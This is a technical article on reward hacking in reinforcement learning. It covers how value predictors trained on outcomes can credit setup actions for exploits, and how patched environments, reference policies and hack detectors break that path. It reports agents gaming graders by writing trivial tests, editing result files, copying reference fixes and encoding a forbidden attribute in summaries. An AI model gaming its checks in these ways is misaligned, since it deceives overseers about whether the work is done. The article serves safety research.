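# Keeping reward hacks out of value predictors by separating the data they are trained on

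## What a value predictor is and how it comes to reward exploits

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding it based on the results. The agent takes an action, responds to the situation that results, and continues until the episode ends. For language-model agents, the reward often comes only at the end. A coding agent may read files, run commands and edit code for dozens of steps before a test suite runs on its final patch. A single reward makes it hard to tell which steps helped, whether the episode failed or succeeded. This difficulty motivates the training method in *SWE-MILE* (2026).

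A value predictor is a model that takes a situation and an action and predicts the reward that will follow. Developers can use it to reward an agent for a useful step as soon as the agent takes it. A reward given now for an action's expected later usefulness is called a foresight reward. The predictor causes problems when it is trained on episodes in which the agent earned its reward by cheating.

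### Measured reward, intended reward and exploits

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent, in each situation $s_i$, towards the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

the reward for this step plus the expected sum of all later rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make distant rewards count for less. Because later rewards count at all, a step that pays nothing can gain credit from what it leads to, and agents learn long plans this way.

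The $r$ in the formula is measured reward, which is the reward the grader gives, including any errors. Intended reward is what the designers would give if they could judge the result correctly. An exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns measured reward without earning intended reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, includes examples of coding agents that hard-code the outputs the unit tests expect or copy a reference solution.

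*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes exploits that take one step from exploits that take several. Both are possible in one of its test environments, where the agent first writes test cases for a programming problem stated in plain language. A model grades the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes the code and is rewarded according to how many of its own tests the code passes. It can cheat in a single step by writing code that recognizes each test input and returns a stored answer. It can also cheat over two steps by first writing tests so simple that almost any code will pass. Simple tests get no more reward than thorough ones, so this exploit raises the reward only when the agent writes the code. The paper calls a hack multi-step when the high return requires at least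 two steps and no single step is enough.

A setup action is a step that earns no reward itself but makes a later exploit possible. The gridworld Camera Dropbox has a clear example. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can then push both boxes into the hole. If this takes ten extra steps, the agent loses 0.10 but gains 1 from the second box.

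Longer tasks generally seem to lead to more exploits. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), whose tasks chain up to seven steps, exploit rates were low for one or two steps and mostly rose with length, with a sharp jump at five. The jump is partly due to the task design, because the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against criteria hidden from the agent.

### The MONA objective

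Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to remove the incentive for setup actions without anyone having to spot the exploit. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a trusted model. No reward from any later step enters the formula. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer, and a clever preparation earns nothing extra if the overseer cannot see the point of it.

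They use a causal diagram of the training setup to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current situation and current rewards but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. In the experiments, they gave both methods exactly the same supervision, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards flowed back to earlier actions. On the programming task, ordinary training produced agents with higher measured reward than MONA but worse scores on good tests that the agents never saw. In a second environment, the agent had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Agents under ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the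 summary. MONA agents did not, and they scored roughly as well as possible without that information.

The method does not prevent one-step exploits, such as making a bad action look good to the overseer. It also lowers performance when the overseer would not recognize the best plan. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for much more capable systems and advised against using it to train the systems of 2025.

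### Why replace the overseer with a predictor

The usual reason for training value predictors on outcomes is the cost of labelling each step. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, call step-by-step human labels for agents prohibitively expensive. They add that developers cannot simply replay an episode many times to see how a step turns out when the step sends an email or deletes a file. Every episode the agent runs already comes with an outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on 3,200 reasoning traces labelled only with their final result, and the model found faulty steps better than GPT-5.4-Instruct or Claude-4.7-Opus did when prompted to find them.

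The argument from cost is now weaker, though, if the overseer can be a model. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a commercial decision model (a model that answers a question with a score and writes no text) grade every action of an agent in training. They paid 22 to 30 dollars per run.

Their experiments provide more evidence about accuracy. In one household task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. When the judge saw the episode only up to each action, it gave 0.20 to opening the microwave and 0.79 to putting the cold mug away. After seeing the whole episode, it gave them 0.76 and 0.60. When these scores supplemented the outcome reward in training, a small agent succeeded on 82.9% of tasks with hindsight scores, on 78 to 79% with scores made in advance, and on 72.8% with the outcome reward alone. The wording of the question mattered as much.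 When the judge with hindsight was asked whether the task would succeed instead of whether the action had helped, the agent trained on its scores succeeded on only 69.3% of tasks. This judge did not learn from outcomes, so the result concerns how much can be learned from seeing what happens after an action. Scores made in advance still brought more than half of the gain, so the overseer's foresight is quite useful even without hindsight.

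A predictor that learns from outcomes can in principle recover some of what the judge missed, because its training data shows what tends to follow from opening microwaves. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast real events, makes the general argument that a realized outcome brings new evidence, while a judge only re-evaluates information the forecaster already had.

There are also strategies nobody would approve in advance. In the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, top players thought its move 37 was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. A value predictor trained on enough finished games could assign it a high value.

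### How current work trains predictors

The simplest recipe takes the final reward of an episode and attaches it to every earlier point as a label, the target that the predictor should output there. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, from Mistral AI, write the objective as the sum over all points of

$$\big(V(h_t) - R\big)^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to that point, $V$ the prediction and $R$ the episode's reward. An average minimizes squared error, so the prediction tends towards the average measured reward that followed similar histories in the fitting data, the episodes from which the predictor learns.

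When an episode can only succeed or fail, the value predictor estimates the probability of success. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) labels every point in an episode with whether the episode eventually succeeded, then scores each action by how much it changes the predicted probability. Another method takes more compute. It samples several continuations from a point and labels that point with the share that reach the right answer. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses this method as a baseline.

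How developers use the prediction affects the risk of exploits. In *Le Critique* it is a baseline that the training procedure subtracts from the actual final reward to reduce noise. This leaves the agent's objective unchanged, so a poor predictor only makes learning noisier. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) use two predictors to train a web-browsing agent at Google DeepMind. One estimates final success, as graded by a language model. The other estimates progress through a list of subgoals, and the agent receives any rise in that estimate as extra reward, so this predictor's errors become part of what the agent maximizes. The agent gets the extra reward only in episodes that reached the goal. This is a sensible guard against useless subgoals, but it doesn't prevent exploits, because an episode that fools the grader counts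 as a success.

Liu, Kai and colleagues tested a standard value predictor by trying different actions from the same starting point and running each to the end several times. Far from the end of the episode, the predictor ranked the actions barely better than chance. Actions that set up an exploit tend to occur there, so a weak predictor may miss them along with honest groundwork. Predictors are improving, however. The training method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on pretraining the predictor on a much larger body of data. *Li²SAO* (2026) includes a lighter reproduction without that pretraining. It still beat the common method of comparing several attempts at the same task on agentic tasks, though it lost on single-turn reasoning and lagged badly in the early steps.

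Better predictors make the exploit problem worse. Suppose that in the programming task, 100 episodes in the fitting data began with thorough tests and the code passed in 50 of them, while another 100 began with trivial tests and the code passed in 90. A good predictor will learn 0.5 for thorough tests and 0.9 for trivial ones, which are correct forecasts of measured reward. If its output replaces $r^A$, the agent earns 0.4 more for trivial tests as soon as it writes them, without planning ahead or receiving any later reward. The agent therefore learns the setup action even with MONA's myopic optimization, because the predictor's labels contain information about the later exploit.

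### Whether approval may depend on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues foresaw this problem and ranked six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines completing the task personally and approves an action if it would help with that. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action is on the assumption that the agent will carry on, but without watching what the agent does next. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments use it.
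3. The overseer delegates the estimate to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. Traders in a market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, expect a high reward, and bid the action up without mentioning why.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in the real environment, and uses the resulting reward. The agent then has a reason to nudge the overseer into completing an exploit unawares.
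5. The agent itself finishes the task in a simulator. The incentives come close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent cannot profit from flaws that the simulator lacks.
6. The overseer plays out the real episode, observes the reward and does the usual calculation, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The list has no separate entry for a predictor that learns from past episodes and scores a new action without seeing its result. Like the prediction market, it forecasts reward regardless of how the agent gets it. If the past episodes come from the agent itself in the flawed environment, the predictor's scores approximate the last item on the list. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried approval learned from outcomes and saw no exploits, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect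 approval.

Farquhar and colleagues take the strict position that approval should not depend on directly observing what the agent's action led to. When they broke this rule by letting a frozen model finish the loan task and using its result as approval, the exploit came back. Their broader reason for the rule is that they doubt humans can reliably tell whether a high-reward plan they can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move, is brilliant or an exploit.

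Even without a value predictor, there is an argument against relying on judgements made in advance. *RLHS* (2025) observes that such judgements depend on what the evaluator believes after dealing with the AI, and the AI's output can shape that belief. It proposes collecting feedback after simulated consequences instead. Farquhar and colleagues respond that this kind of hindsight treats sycophancy, a one-step exploit, but allows multi-step ones, and that other methods should deal with the one-step kind.

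The argument for training on outcome data with separation is that outcomes from exploiting episodes corrupt a value predictor, but not all outcomes do. Separation is any rule that keeps exploits out of the data used to fit the predictor. Developers might collect episodes in a copy of the environment with the known flaws removed, or on held-out tasks. They might also have a frozen, trusted policy complete the episodes in place of the agent, or discard episodes that a hack detector flags. If the rule works, the predictor gains the accuracy of training on realized outcomes, and the agent still optimizes one step at a time.

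Even then, every form of separation gives up some of MONA's main advantage, which is that nobody has to recognize the exploit, because someone must know the flaws, trust the policy or believe the detector. The agent would also no longer be confined to plans that make sense to a human, since a predictor trained only on honest episodes would still assign high value to honest strategies that no overseer understands. Whether that is a drawback or the purpose of separating the data depends on how far one trusts the grader once the exploits are gone.

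That trust matters because separation only selects which episodes the predictor learns from and leaves their rewards unchanged. Developers who could judge every result correctly would replace the measured reward with the intended reward and would not need separation. An episode that passes the rule keeps the reward the grader gave it, so if nobody noticed that its tests were trivial, it enters the fitting data with full marks.

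## Where the path from exploit to label can be cut

An exploit gets into a value predictor's labels through five events. The task has a flaw, the agent takes a setup action, and a later action uses the flaw. The grader then rewards the result. Finally, developers keep the episode as training data for the predictor, and the reward becomes the label of every earlier action, including the setup action. If any of the five doesn't happen, the setup action gets no credit for the exploit.

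### How the exploit gets past MONA

The practice of tracing such paths comes from causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, applied to agents that interfere with their own reward. In these diagrams an arrow runs from each action, situation or reward to whatever it directly affects. The proof about MONA by Farquhar and colleagues uses a simple test: an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it optimizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning contains the chain

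$$a_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j,$$

which is how an agent that blocks a camera profits from the second box. MONA leaves these arrows in place and only takes the later rewards out of what the agent optimizes.

A predictor trained on outcomes opens another route, through earlier episodes:

$$\text{earlier setup action} \to \text{exploit} \to \text{measured reward} \to \text{label} \to \text{predictor} \to \text{foresight reward now}.$$

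The theorem still holds, since the agent's present action cannot change the labels of episodes that have already ended. But it gives no protection here, because the agent receives the foresight reward immediately.

### Which link each separation breaks

Patched environments act on the first link, since the agent can still take the setup action but cannot benefit from it. The flaws are often ordinary. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on several kinds of task at once, coding agents found copies of the reference solution in the Git history, build folders and package caches. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering.

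Held-out tasks, which the agent does not train on, can also weaken the first link, but only if the flaw is rarer among them. If all the tasks share a grader, its flaws affect the held-out tasks too. The agent may exploit unfamiliar tasks less often, which would weaken the third link as well.

A reference policy can cut the path at the third link. If it finishes the episode without exploiting the flaw, the label records what the setup action is worth when no exploit follows.

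Hack detectors act on the last link, after the agent has exploited the flaw and the grader has rewarded it, so developers can only discard the episode. Leaving this link alone can raise the share of exploits in the data, because many training pipelines select episodes by their reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can edit the file that checks its answer. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, which removed honest failures but kept every exploit that worked. About 1.2% of the kept solutions were exploits. After fine-tuning on this data and then reinforcement learning, two models that had previously not learned to cheat did so in 80 to 90% of episodes at their peak. The solutions were demonstrations for the agent to copy, but selecting a predictor's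 training data this way would also raise its share of exploits. In one early run of *Maco-RL*, exploits made up 12.33% of all episodes in one environment and 42.84% of those that earned reward.

None of the four separations acts on the second link, because the predictor needs episodes that contain the setup action to learn what that action is worth when it isn't used for an exploit.

The fourth link, the grader's reward for the exploit, breaks only when the grader itself is better. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents hours, 15 of the 20 audited tasks drew at least one exploit attempt. Some attempts ran to 30 or 40 steps or more, but none earned reward. A predictor trained on those episodes would correctly learn that the setup actions lead to no reward, so failed exploits are good fitting data. Heath changed the reward in another way, by training one classifier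 to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and using the difference as approval. An exploit then counts against the actions that led to it. This works in a gridworld where the code can identify which episodes were hacks. Developers who could do the same on real tasks could correct the reward directly.

The method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) cuts the path in two places. It trains agents to estimate value from observed rewards, including flawed ones, but starts them on data free or nearly free of exploits. For four gridworlds, this data came from copies without the flaw. In one of these games, a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, so the copy has no switch. For three simulated robot tasks, the data came from random movements in the flawed environment, because these rarely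 trigger the hidden bonus.

The agent then entered the flawed environment, where the method screened any new experience whose reward differed much from the reward model's prediction. It trained two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without, and scored both with the current value estimate. If the new experience lowered the score, the method discarded it. The resulting agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. This second cut depends on the clean start, because a value estimate that already included exploits would give the copy trained on the exploit a higher score. The clean start was not enough alone, since on the robot tasks a policy that stopped learning after the clean data did much worse.

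### Three ways to start a programming task

A small example shows how much difference a cut makes. A coding agent prepares its tests and then writes the code. The grader reports pass or fail, so the average label is the share of episodes that pass. The agent can begin by writing thorough tests, leaving the file that records the test results open to editing, or writing weak tests.

| First action | What happens afterwards | Average label | Correct programs if the agent continues honestly |
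|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 60% pass, and all of these are correct | 0.60 | 60% |
| Results file left open | In 80% of episodes the agent edits the file and always passes; in the other 20% it works honestly and passes 30% of the time | 0.86 | 30% |
| Weak tests | 30% are correct, 60% are wrong but pass, 10% fail | 0.90 | 30% |

The label for the open file is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$. For weak tests it is $0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$. Thorough tests lead to twice as many correct programs as either alternative but have the lowest label. An agent that maximizes the predictor's output gains 0.26 over thorough tests by leaving the file open and 0.30 by writing weak tests.

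The figures are invented, but real exploit rates can exceed 80%. In the final evaluation by Khalifa and colleagues, one model cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely output, almost entirely by rewriting the check so that it always succeeded. Rates vary a great deal between models, and a Llama model of about the same size, trained the same way, hardly cheated.

In the example, two thirds of the programs that pass the weak tests are wrong, which is a higher share than any measured on tests that developers wrote. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, audited 1,854 distinct passing patches from SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something. By this rule, 26.1% were wrong and another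 37.3% were undecided. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests of a popular coding benchmark and rejected 19.78% of the 11,041 patches with which 30 leading agents had passed the original tests.

An agent that writes its own tests can make them much weaker than that. In the programming task of Farquhar and colleagues, the agent under ordinary training was once asked to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then a function that returned its input unchanged.

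### Who has to do the exploiting

The two bad actions in the example differ in what has to happen next for them to raise the reward. An open results file raises it only if someone edits the file, so the label falls to 0.3 if an honest programmer takes over. Weak tests raise the reward no matter who continues, even if that person tries to do the job properly and makes a mistake.

Yu and colleagues describe a clear case of the second sort. A task asked for a change to how a database tool sends a password to another program that accepts only text. The tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches that left out the conversion to text still passed. Nothing suggests that the agents that wrote them were looking for a loophole.

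Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such mistakes by training small models to solve short Python exercises. The rewards came from either the original tests, about three per exercise, or roughly a hundred generated ones. The original tests rewarded wrong programs at about the same rate throughout training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong answers. So the weak tests seem to have rewarded errors that the models would have made anyway.

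More data does not shrink this kind of error. Random grading mistakes cancel out over many episodes, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. A predictor trained on a million episodes that began with weak tests will only converge more closely on a value of 0.9.

This difference affects which separation to choose. Handing the episode to a trusted policy helps with the open file, but a trusted policy also makes honest mistakes, and weak tests will reward them. A detector that looks for signs of cheating may find none in those episodes.

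The same exploit can also move from one kind to the other during training. Farquhar and colleagues tested how much the trick of hiding nationality in a loan summary depended on the agent's own later decision. They gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model and measured how much less reward it earned than the agent, as a share of the agent's reward. Early in ordinary training the gap was small, because a negative summary was enough to make the frozen model reject the applicant. By the end the gap was around half, because the agent had learned to read hints that the frozen model missed. Rollouts from a frozen policy would therefore have passed on most of the exploit's value at first and much less later.

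However, the gap alone does not identify an exploit. The MONA agent had about as large a gap, though it had learned to make good decisions from neutral summaries.

### The exploit share

For actions such as leaving the file open, the damage depends on one number, the exploit share. This is the fraction of episodes containing an exploit, among those that follow the action and are kept for fitting.

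Suppose the flaw exists in a share $f$ of tasks, and the agent exploits it in a share $e$ of the episodes where it exists. The fraction of episodes with an exploit is then $p = fe$. A hack detector flags a share $r$ of the exploiting episodes, its recall, and developers discard them. Assume for simplicity that the detector never flags an honest episode. Out of every episode that follows the setup action, a share $p(1-r)$ is exploiting and survives, and a share $1-p$ is honest and survives. The exploit share is the first divided by the sum of the two:

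$$q = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)} = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

Without a detector, $r = 0$ and $q = p$. With a perfect one, $q = 0$. In between, the share falls more slowly than one might expect. If $p$ is 0.8 and the detector catches half of the exploits, $q$ falls to 0.67 and not to 0.4, because the discarded episodes also leave the total. It is easier to follow in terms of odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-r)\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

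Filtering multiplies the odds of an exploit by $1-r$, so here they go from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1. If every episode after the action is an exploit, only the exploits that the detector misses remain, so $q$ stays at 1 unless recall is perfect. If the detector also removes honest episodes, the share of exploits is larger than the formula gives.

The separations change different quantities in the formula. Patching the environment lowers $f$, and well-chosen held-out tasks may also lower it. Using a reference policy replaces the agent's $e$ with the reference policy's. Only the detector changes $r$.

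The rate $p$ applies to a single action, so an average over all episodes can be misleading. If the agent leaves the file open in a tenth of its episodes and exploits 80% of those, only 8% of all episodes contain an exploit. A developer might conclude from that 8% that the problem is small, even though the label for leaving the file open is 0.86.

$p$ also changes during training. *SimHack* (2026), a paper on forecasting when reward hacking takes over a training run, tracks the share of hacking episodes at each step and defines onset as the step where that share crosses a threshold, such as one half. Runs with the same recipe can reach onset at different times, and a higher initial share does not always lead to an earlier onset. Data collected early may therefore have a very different $p$ from data collected a few hundred steps later, even though the flaw is the same.

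### When a leak reverses the ranking

The label of a setup action is the average of the honest and exploiting payoffs, weighted by the exploit share:

$$L = (1-q)\,h + q\,x,$$

where $h$ is the average measured reward of honest continuations and $x$ that of exploiting ones. The run in *Maco-RL* gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If each episode there either earned full reward or nothing, and every exploit earned it, then about 29% of episodes were paid, while honest episodes succeeded only about 19% of the time. The average label was about half as high again as honest work deserved.

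A label that is too high does not necessarily mislead the agent. The agent compares actions, so the leak does its damage when the setup action overtakes a better one. If the better action has an honest label $g$, this happens when

$$q > \frac{g-h}{x-h}.$$

In the example $g$ is 0.6, $h$ is 0.3 and $x$ is 1, so the limit is $0.3/0.7 = 3/7$, or about 43%. An exploit share of 10% gives the open file a label of 0.37, which is too high but harmless. An exploit share of 80% is far above the limit. If the grader trusted the results file in only half of the tasks, the same agent would have $p = 0.4$ and the label would be 0.58. That is only 0.02 below the value for thorough tests, so the predictor's own errors could still rank the open file higher.

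Graders that reject correct work lower the limit. In the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejected some correct fix, often because the test required behaviour that wasn't in the task description. Suppose the grader in the example wrongly fails a third of correct programs. Honest work then earns 0.4 after thorough tests and 0.2 after leaving the file open, but editing the file still always succeeds, so the limit drops from 43% to 25%. Separation doesn't correct this error, because the rejected episodes are honest and stay in the data.

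The focus on ranking may also explain why two experiments found that weak tests did little harm. Zhang's models collected 8.37 percentage points of extra reward from the original tests, yet on new exercises they scored only 0.20 points below the models trained with the larger set of tests. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests, which caught a quarter of the wrong patches, and detected no change in performance on new tasks. In both cases the tests came with the task, so the agent could not choose weaker ones, and the extra reward probably went to competing actions about equally. Weak tests did do harm in the programming task of Farquhar and colleagues, where the agent wrote its own tests.

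The formula gives no safe exploit share for weak tests that the agent writes itself. The honest payoff $h$ is meant to be what an action earns when nobody cheats, and after weak tests that is 0.9, so the label is above 0.6 even before anyone attempts an exploit.

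## Fitting in environments with the flaws removed

To fit a predictor in a patched environment, developers remove the flaws they know about from a copy of the training environment and run the agent there. The predictor learns from these episodes and then scores the agent in the original environment, where the flaws remain.

If developers could patch every environment, they might train the agent in the patched copies instead of fitting a predictor. A predictor is more useful when the copy covers only some of the tasks, runs slowly or differs from the real environment. Opryshko and colleagues found that policies trained only on clean data transferred imperfectly to the full environment. Fitting in a copy is also less strict than MONA, since Farquhar and colleagues placed simulated outcomes near the risky end of their ranking.

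### Two ways to patch a flaw

In the programming example, the labels in the flawed environment are 0.60 for thorough tests, 0.86 for leaving the results file open to editing and 0.90 for weak tests.

One kind of patch removes the exploiting action. For example, developers can lock the results file before the episode starts, so the agent can't leave it open or edit it. The fitting data then contains no labeled examples of an open results file. When the agent later leaves the file open in the original environment, the predictor's score is a guess based on the starts of episodes in its fitting data.

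The other kind keeps the action but removes its reward. The file stays open, but the grader ignores it and runs the tests itself on a separate machine. At first the agent would probably still edit the file in 80% of these episodes. If it does so instead of writing a working program, those episodes now fail, and the label for leaving the file open drops to $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. Once the agent stops editing the file and works honestly, the label rises to 0.30. Both values are far below 0.60, so the predictor ranks thorough tests higher. The predictor also learns that editing the file brings no reward, which matters because the agent edits the file before it submits its program, so the edit gets its own score.

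| First action | Original environment | File locked | Grader ignores the file | Grader ignores the file and adds hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Results file left open | 0.86 | no data | 0.06 to 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Weak tests | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The second kind of patch produces useful data only while the agent still tries the exploit, which may not be for long. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, repaired environments while an agent trained in them. In one run, the agent initially used exploits in 88.3% of its training episodes, but the rate fell to zero within two training steps. Developers who want labels for failed exploits should therefore keep those early episodes. The same agent still used exploits in about 86% of its attempts on unpatched test tasks, so its clean behaviour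 in the repaired environments was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Most real patches for coding agents fall between the two kinds, because an agent with a shell can type any command. Suppose developers delete the Git history that contains the reference solution. The agent can still search for it, and the failed search gets a correct low label. But the agent never finds the solution, so the predictor has no data on copying it.

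### When developers know about only one flaw

The fourth column of the table covers the case where developers found the problem with the results file but not the weak tests. The label for weak tests is still 0.90, so an agent that maximizes the predictor's output still gains 0.30 by writing weak tests rather than thorough ones. If the developers had found the weak tests but missed the results file, the agent would leave the file open and gain 0.26. Each patch is correct, but neither makes the agent write thorough tests.

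*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of cooperating agents in 147 environments, describes a set of coding tasks in which agents could read the upstream fix in the Git history. After the developers scrubbed the history, 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, while the others earned 0.05. A predictor fitted on all 66 sessions would assign the download more than ten times the value of honest work, even though the developers had already patched the environment once.

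A partial repair can also leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose developers add hidden tests that catch a share $c$ of the wrong programs that weak tests let through. The label for weak tests becomes

$$0.3 + 0.6\,(1-c),$$

which is below 0.60 only if $c$ is more than one half. The 493 tests that Zhang and colleagues added to SWE-Gym caught a quarter of the wrong patches. With that rate, the label in the example would be 0.75, and the agent would still prefer weak tests.

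### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Opryshko and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on learning values from clean data first. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), starts an agent on clean data and then screens what it learns in the flawed environment. They tested it on small neural networks, so the results are more relevant to the principle than to language-model agents.

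#### Where the clean data came from

The researchers call their clean copies of the four gridworlds "Safe" variants. In Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes, but a bucket in the full version makes every cell look like a watered tomato, so the Safe variant has no bucket. In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but the full version has a cell that gives a bonus of 5 each time the agent steps on it, and the highest-reward way to collect the bonus involves pushing the box down.

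Absent Supervisor has a shortcut through a punishment cell. The observed reward includes the punishment only when a supervisor is present, while the intended reward always includes it. The supervisor is present about half the time in the full version and always present in the Safe variant. The agent can still take the shortcut in the Safe variant, but doing so never earns it a higher observed reward.

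The three robot tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo and needed no special variant. Opryshko and colleagues added a false bonus to each one. The robot arm gets 50 points for holding its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. The two running robots get a bonus that imitates a failing sensor when they run fast with hard ground contact or with the front of the body close to the ground. Random movements hardly ever meet these conditions, so they could supply the clean data, whereas undirected exploration in the gridworlds found the exploits quickly.

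#### The rule for admitting new experience

MCVL maintains two learned functions. $\hat R(s,a)$ predicts the reward for a single step, and $\hat Q(s,a)$ predicts the total later reward, which makes it a value predictor. Together they estimate the return of a sequence of $n$ steps:

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n).$$

The method trains its two temporary copies of the agent for the same number of steps, usually several thousand. It then runs the resulting policies, $\pi^+$ trained with the new experience and $\pi^0$ trained without it, from the same starting states and averages $\hat G$ over each policy's runs. $\hat R$ and $\hat Q$ stay fixed during this comparison. The method admits the experience if the average for $\pi^+$ is at least as high as for $\pi^0$. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

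The copies need long training. When the researchers compared the policy before and after a single update, the check did not reliably prevent exploits, because the policy changed only once $\hat Q$ already assigned the exploit a high value. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward also removed legitimate discoveries, and the agent never reached the best policy. Replacing the reward of rejected experiences with a large penalty worked less well than discarding them. The penalties accumulated in the data, so the trained copies no longer tried the exploit and the comparison became less reliable.

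#### The guarantee

The guarantee assumes that the estimate of a policy's return, $\hat J(\pi)$, is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ for the policies being compared:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J^*(\pi)| \le \epsilon,$$

where $J^*(\pi)$ is the policy's true return under the intended reward. If learning from an experience would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, the method rejects it. For example, suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5, $\pi^0$ truly earns 10 and $\pi^+$ truly earns 8.5. The estimate for $\pi^0$ is at least 9.5 and the estimate for $\pi^+$ is at most 9, so $\pi^+$ always loses. By the same reasoning, the method never rejects an experience that would raise the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, and an experience that it admits lowers the true return by at most $2\epsilon$.

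The difficulty is in the assumption. With an exact simulation of the environment, Opryshko and colleagues show that

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q,$$

where $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error of $\hat R$ over all situations and actions, and $\epsilon_Q$ is the largest error of $\hat Q$. Both count errors against the intended reward. With the usual gridworld settings of $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, the right-hand side is about $15.7\,\epsilon_R + 0.21\,\epsilon_Q$. Suppose $\hat R$ overrates a single exploit by one point. The loss that the guarantee tolerates, $2\epsilon$, can then exceed 31, in an environment where the best and worst conceivable returns are only 40 apart. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the reward model is already right about exploits, including exploits that never occurred in the clean data.

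They acknowledge that a small $\epsilon$ is not guaranteed in general, but argue that the bound is pessimistic because the same estimator scores both policies from the same starting states, so many of its errors cancel.

#### Results over seven tasks

The experiments compared MCVL with an "oracle", the same learning algorithm trained on the intended reward, on seven tasks with ten random seeds each. MCVL finished close to the oracle on every task, while the ordinary learners exploited the flaws. On three gridworlds, MCVL reached strong performance faster than the oracle. A policy that stopped learning after the clean data lagged on the robot tasks.

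The most relevant comparison for a value predictor is Freeze RM, which fits the reward model on the early data, freezes it, and then lets the agent learn from the model's predictions in the flawed environment without any screening. This resembles fitting a predictor in a patched copy of the environment and using it elsewhere. Freeze RM matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks, so clean data alone is often enough.

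The method did badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten seeds did worse than the oracle's worst seed. The environment's Safe variant keeps the shortcut and gives it a correct low reward, which should be the best kind of patch. However, the supervisor is always present in that variant, so the reward model was never trained on the room without one. Developers should therefore try to patch a flaw without changing the predictor's observations. Making the grader silently ignore the results file does this better than visibly locking the file.

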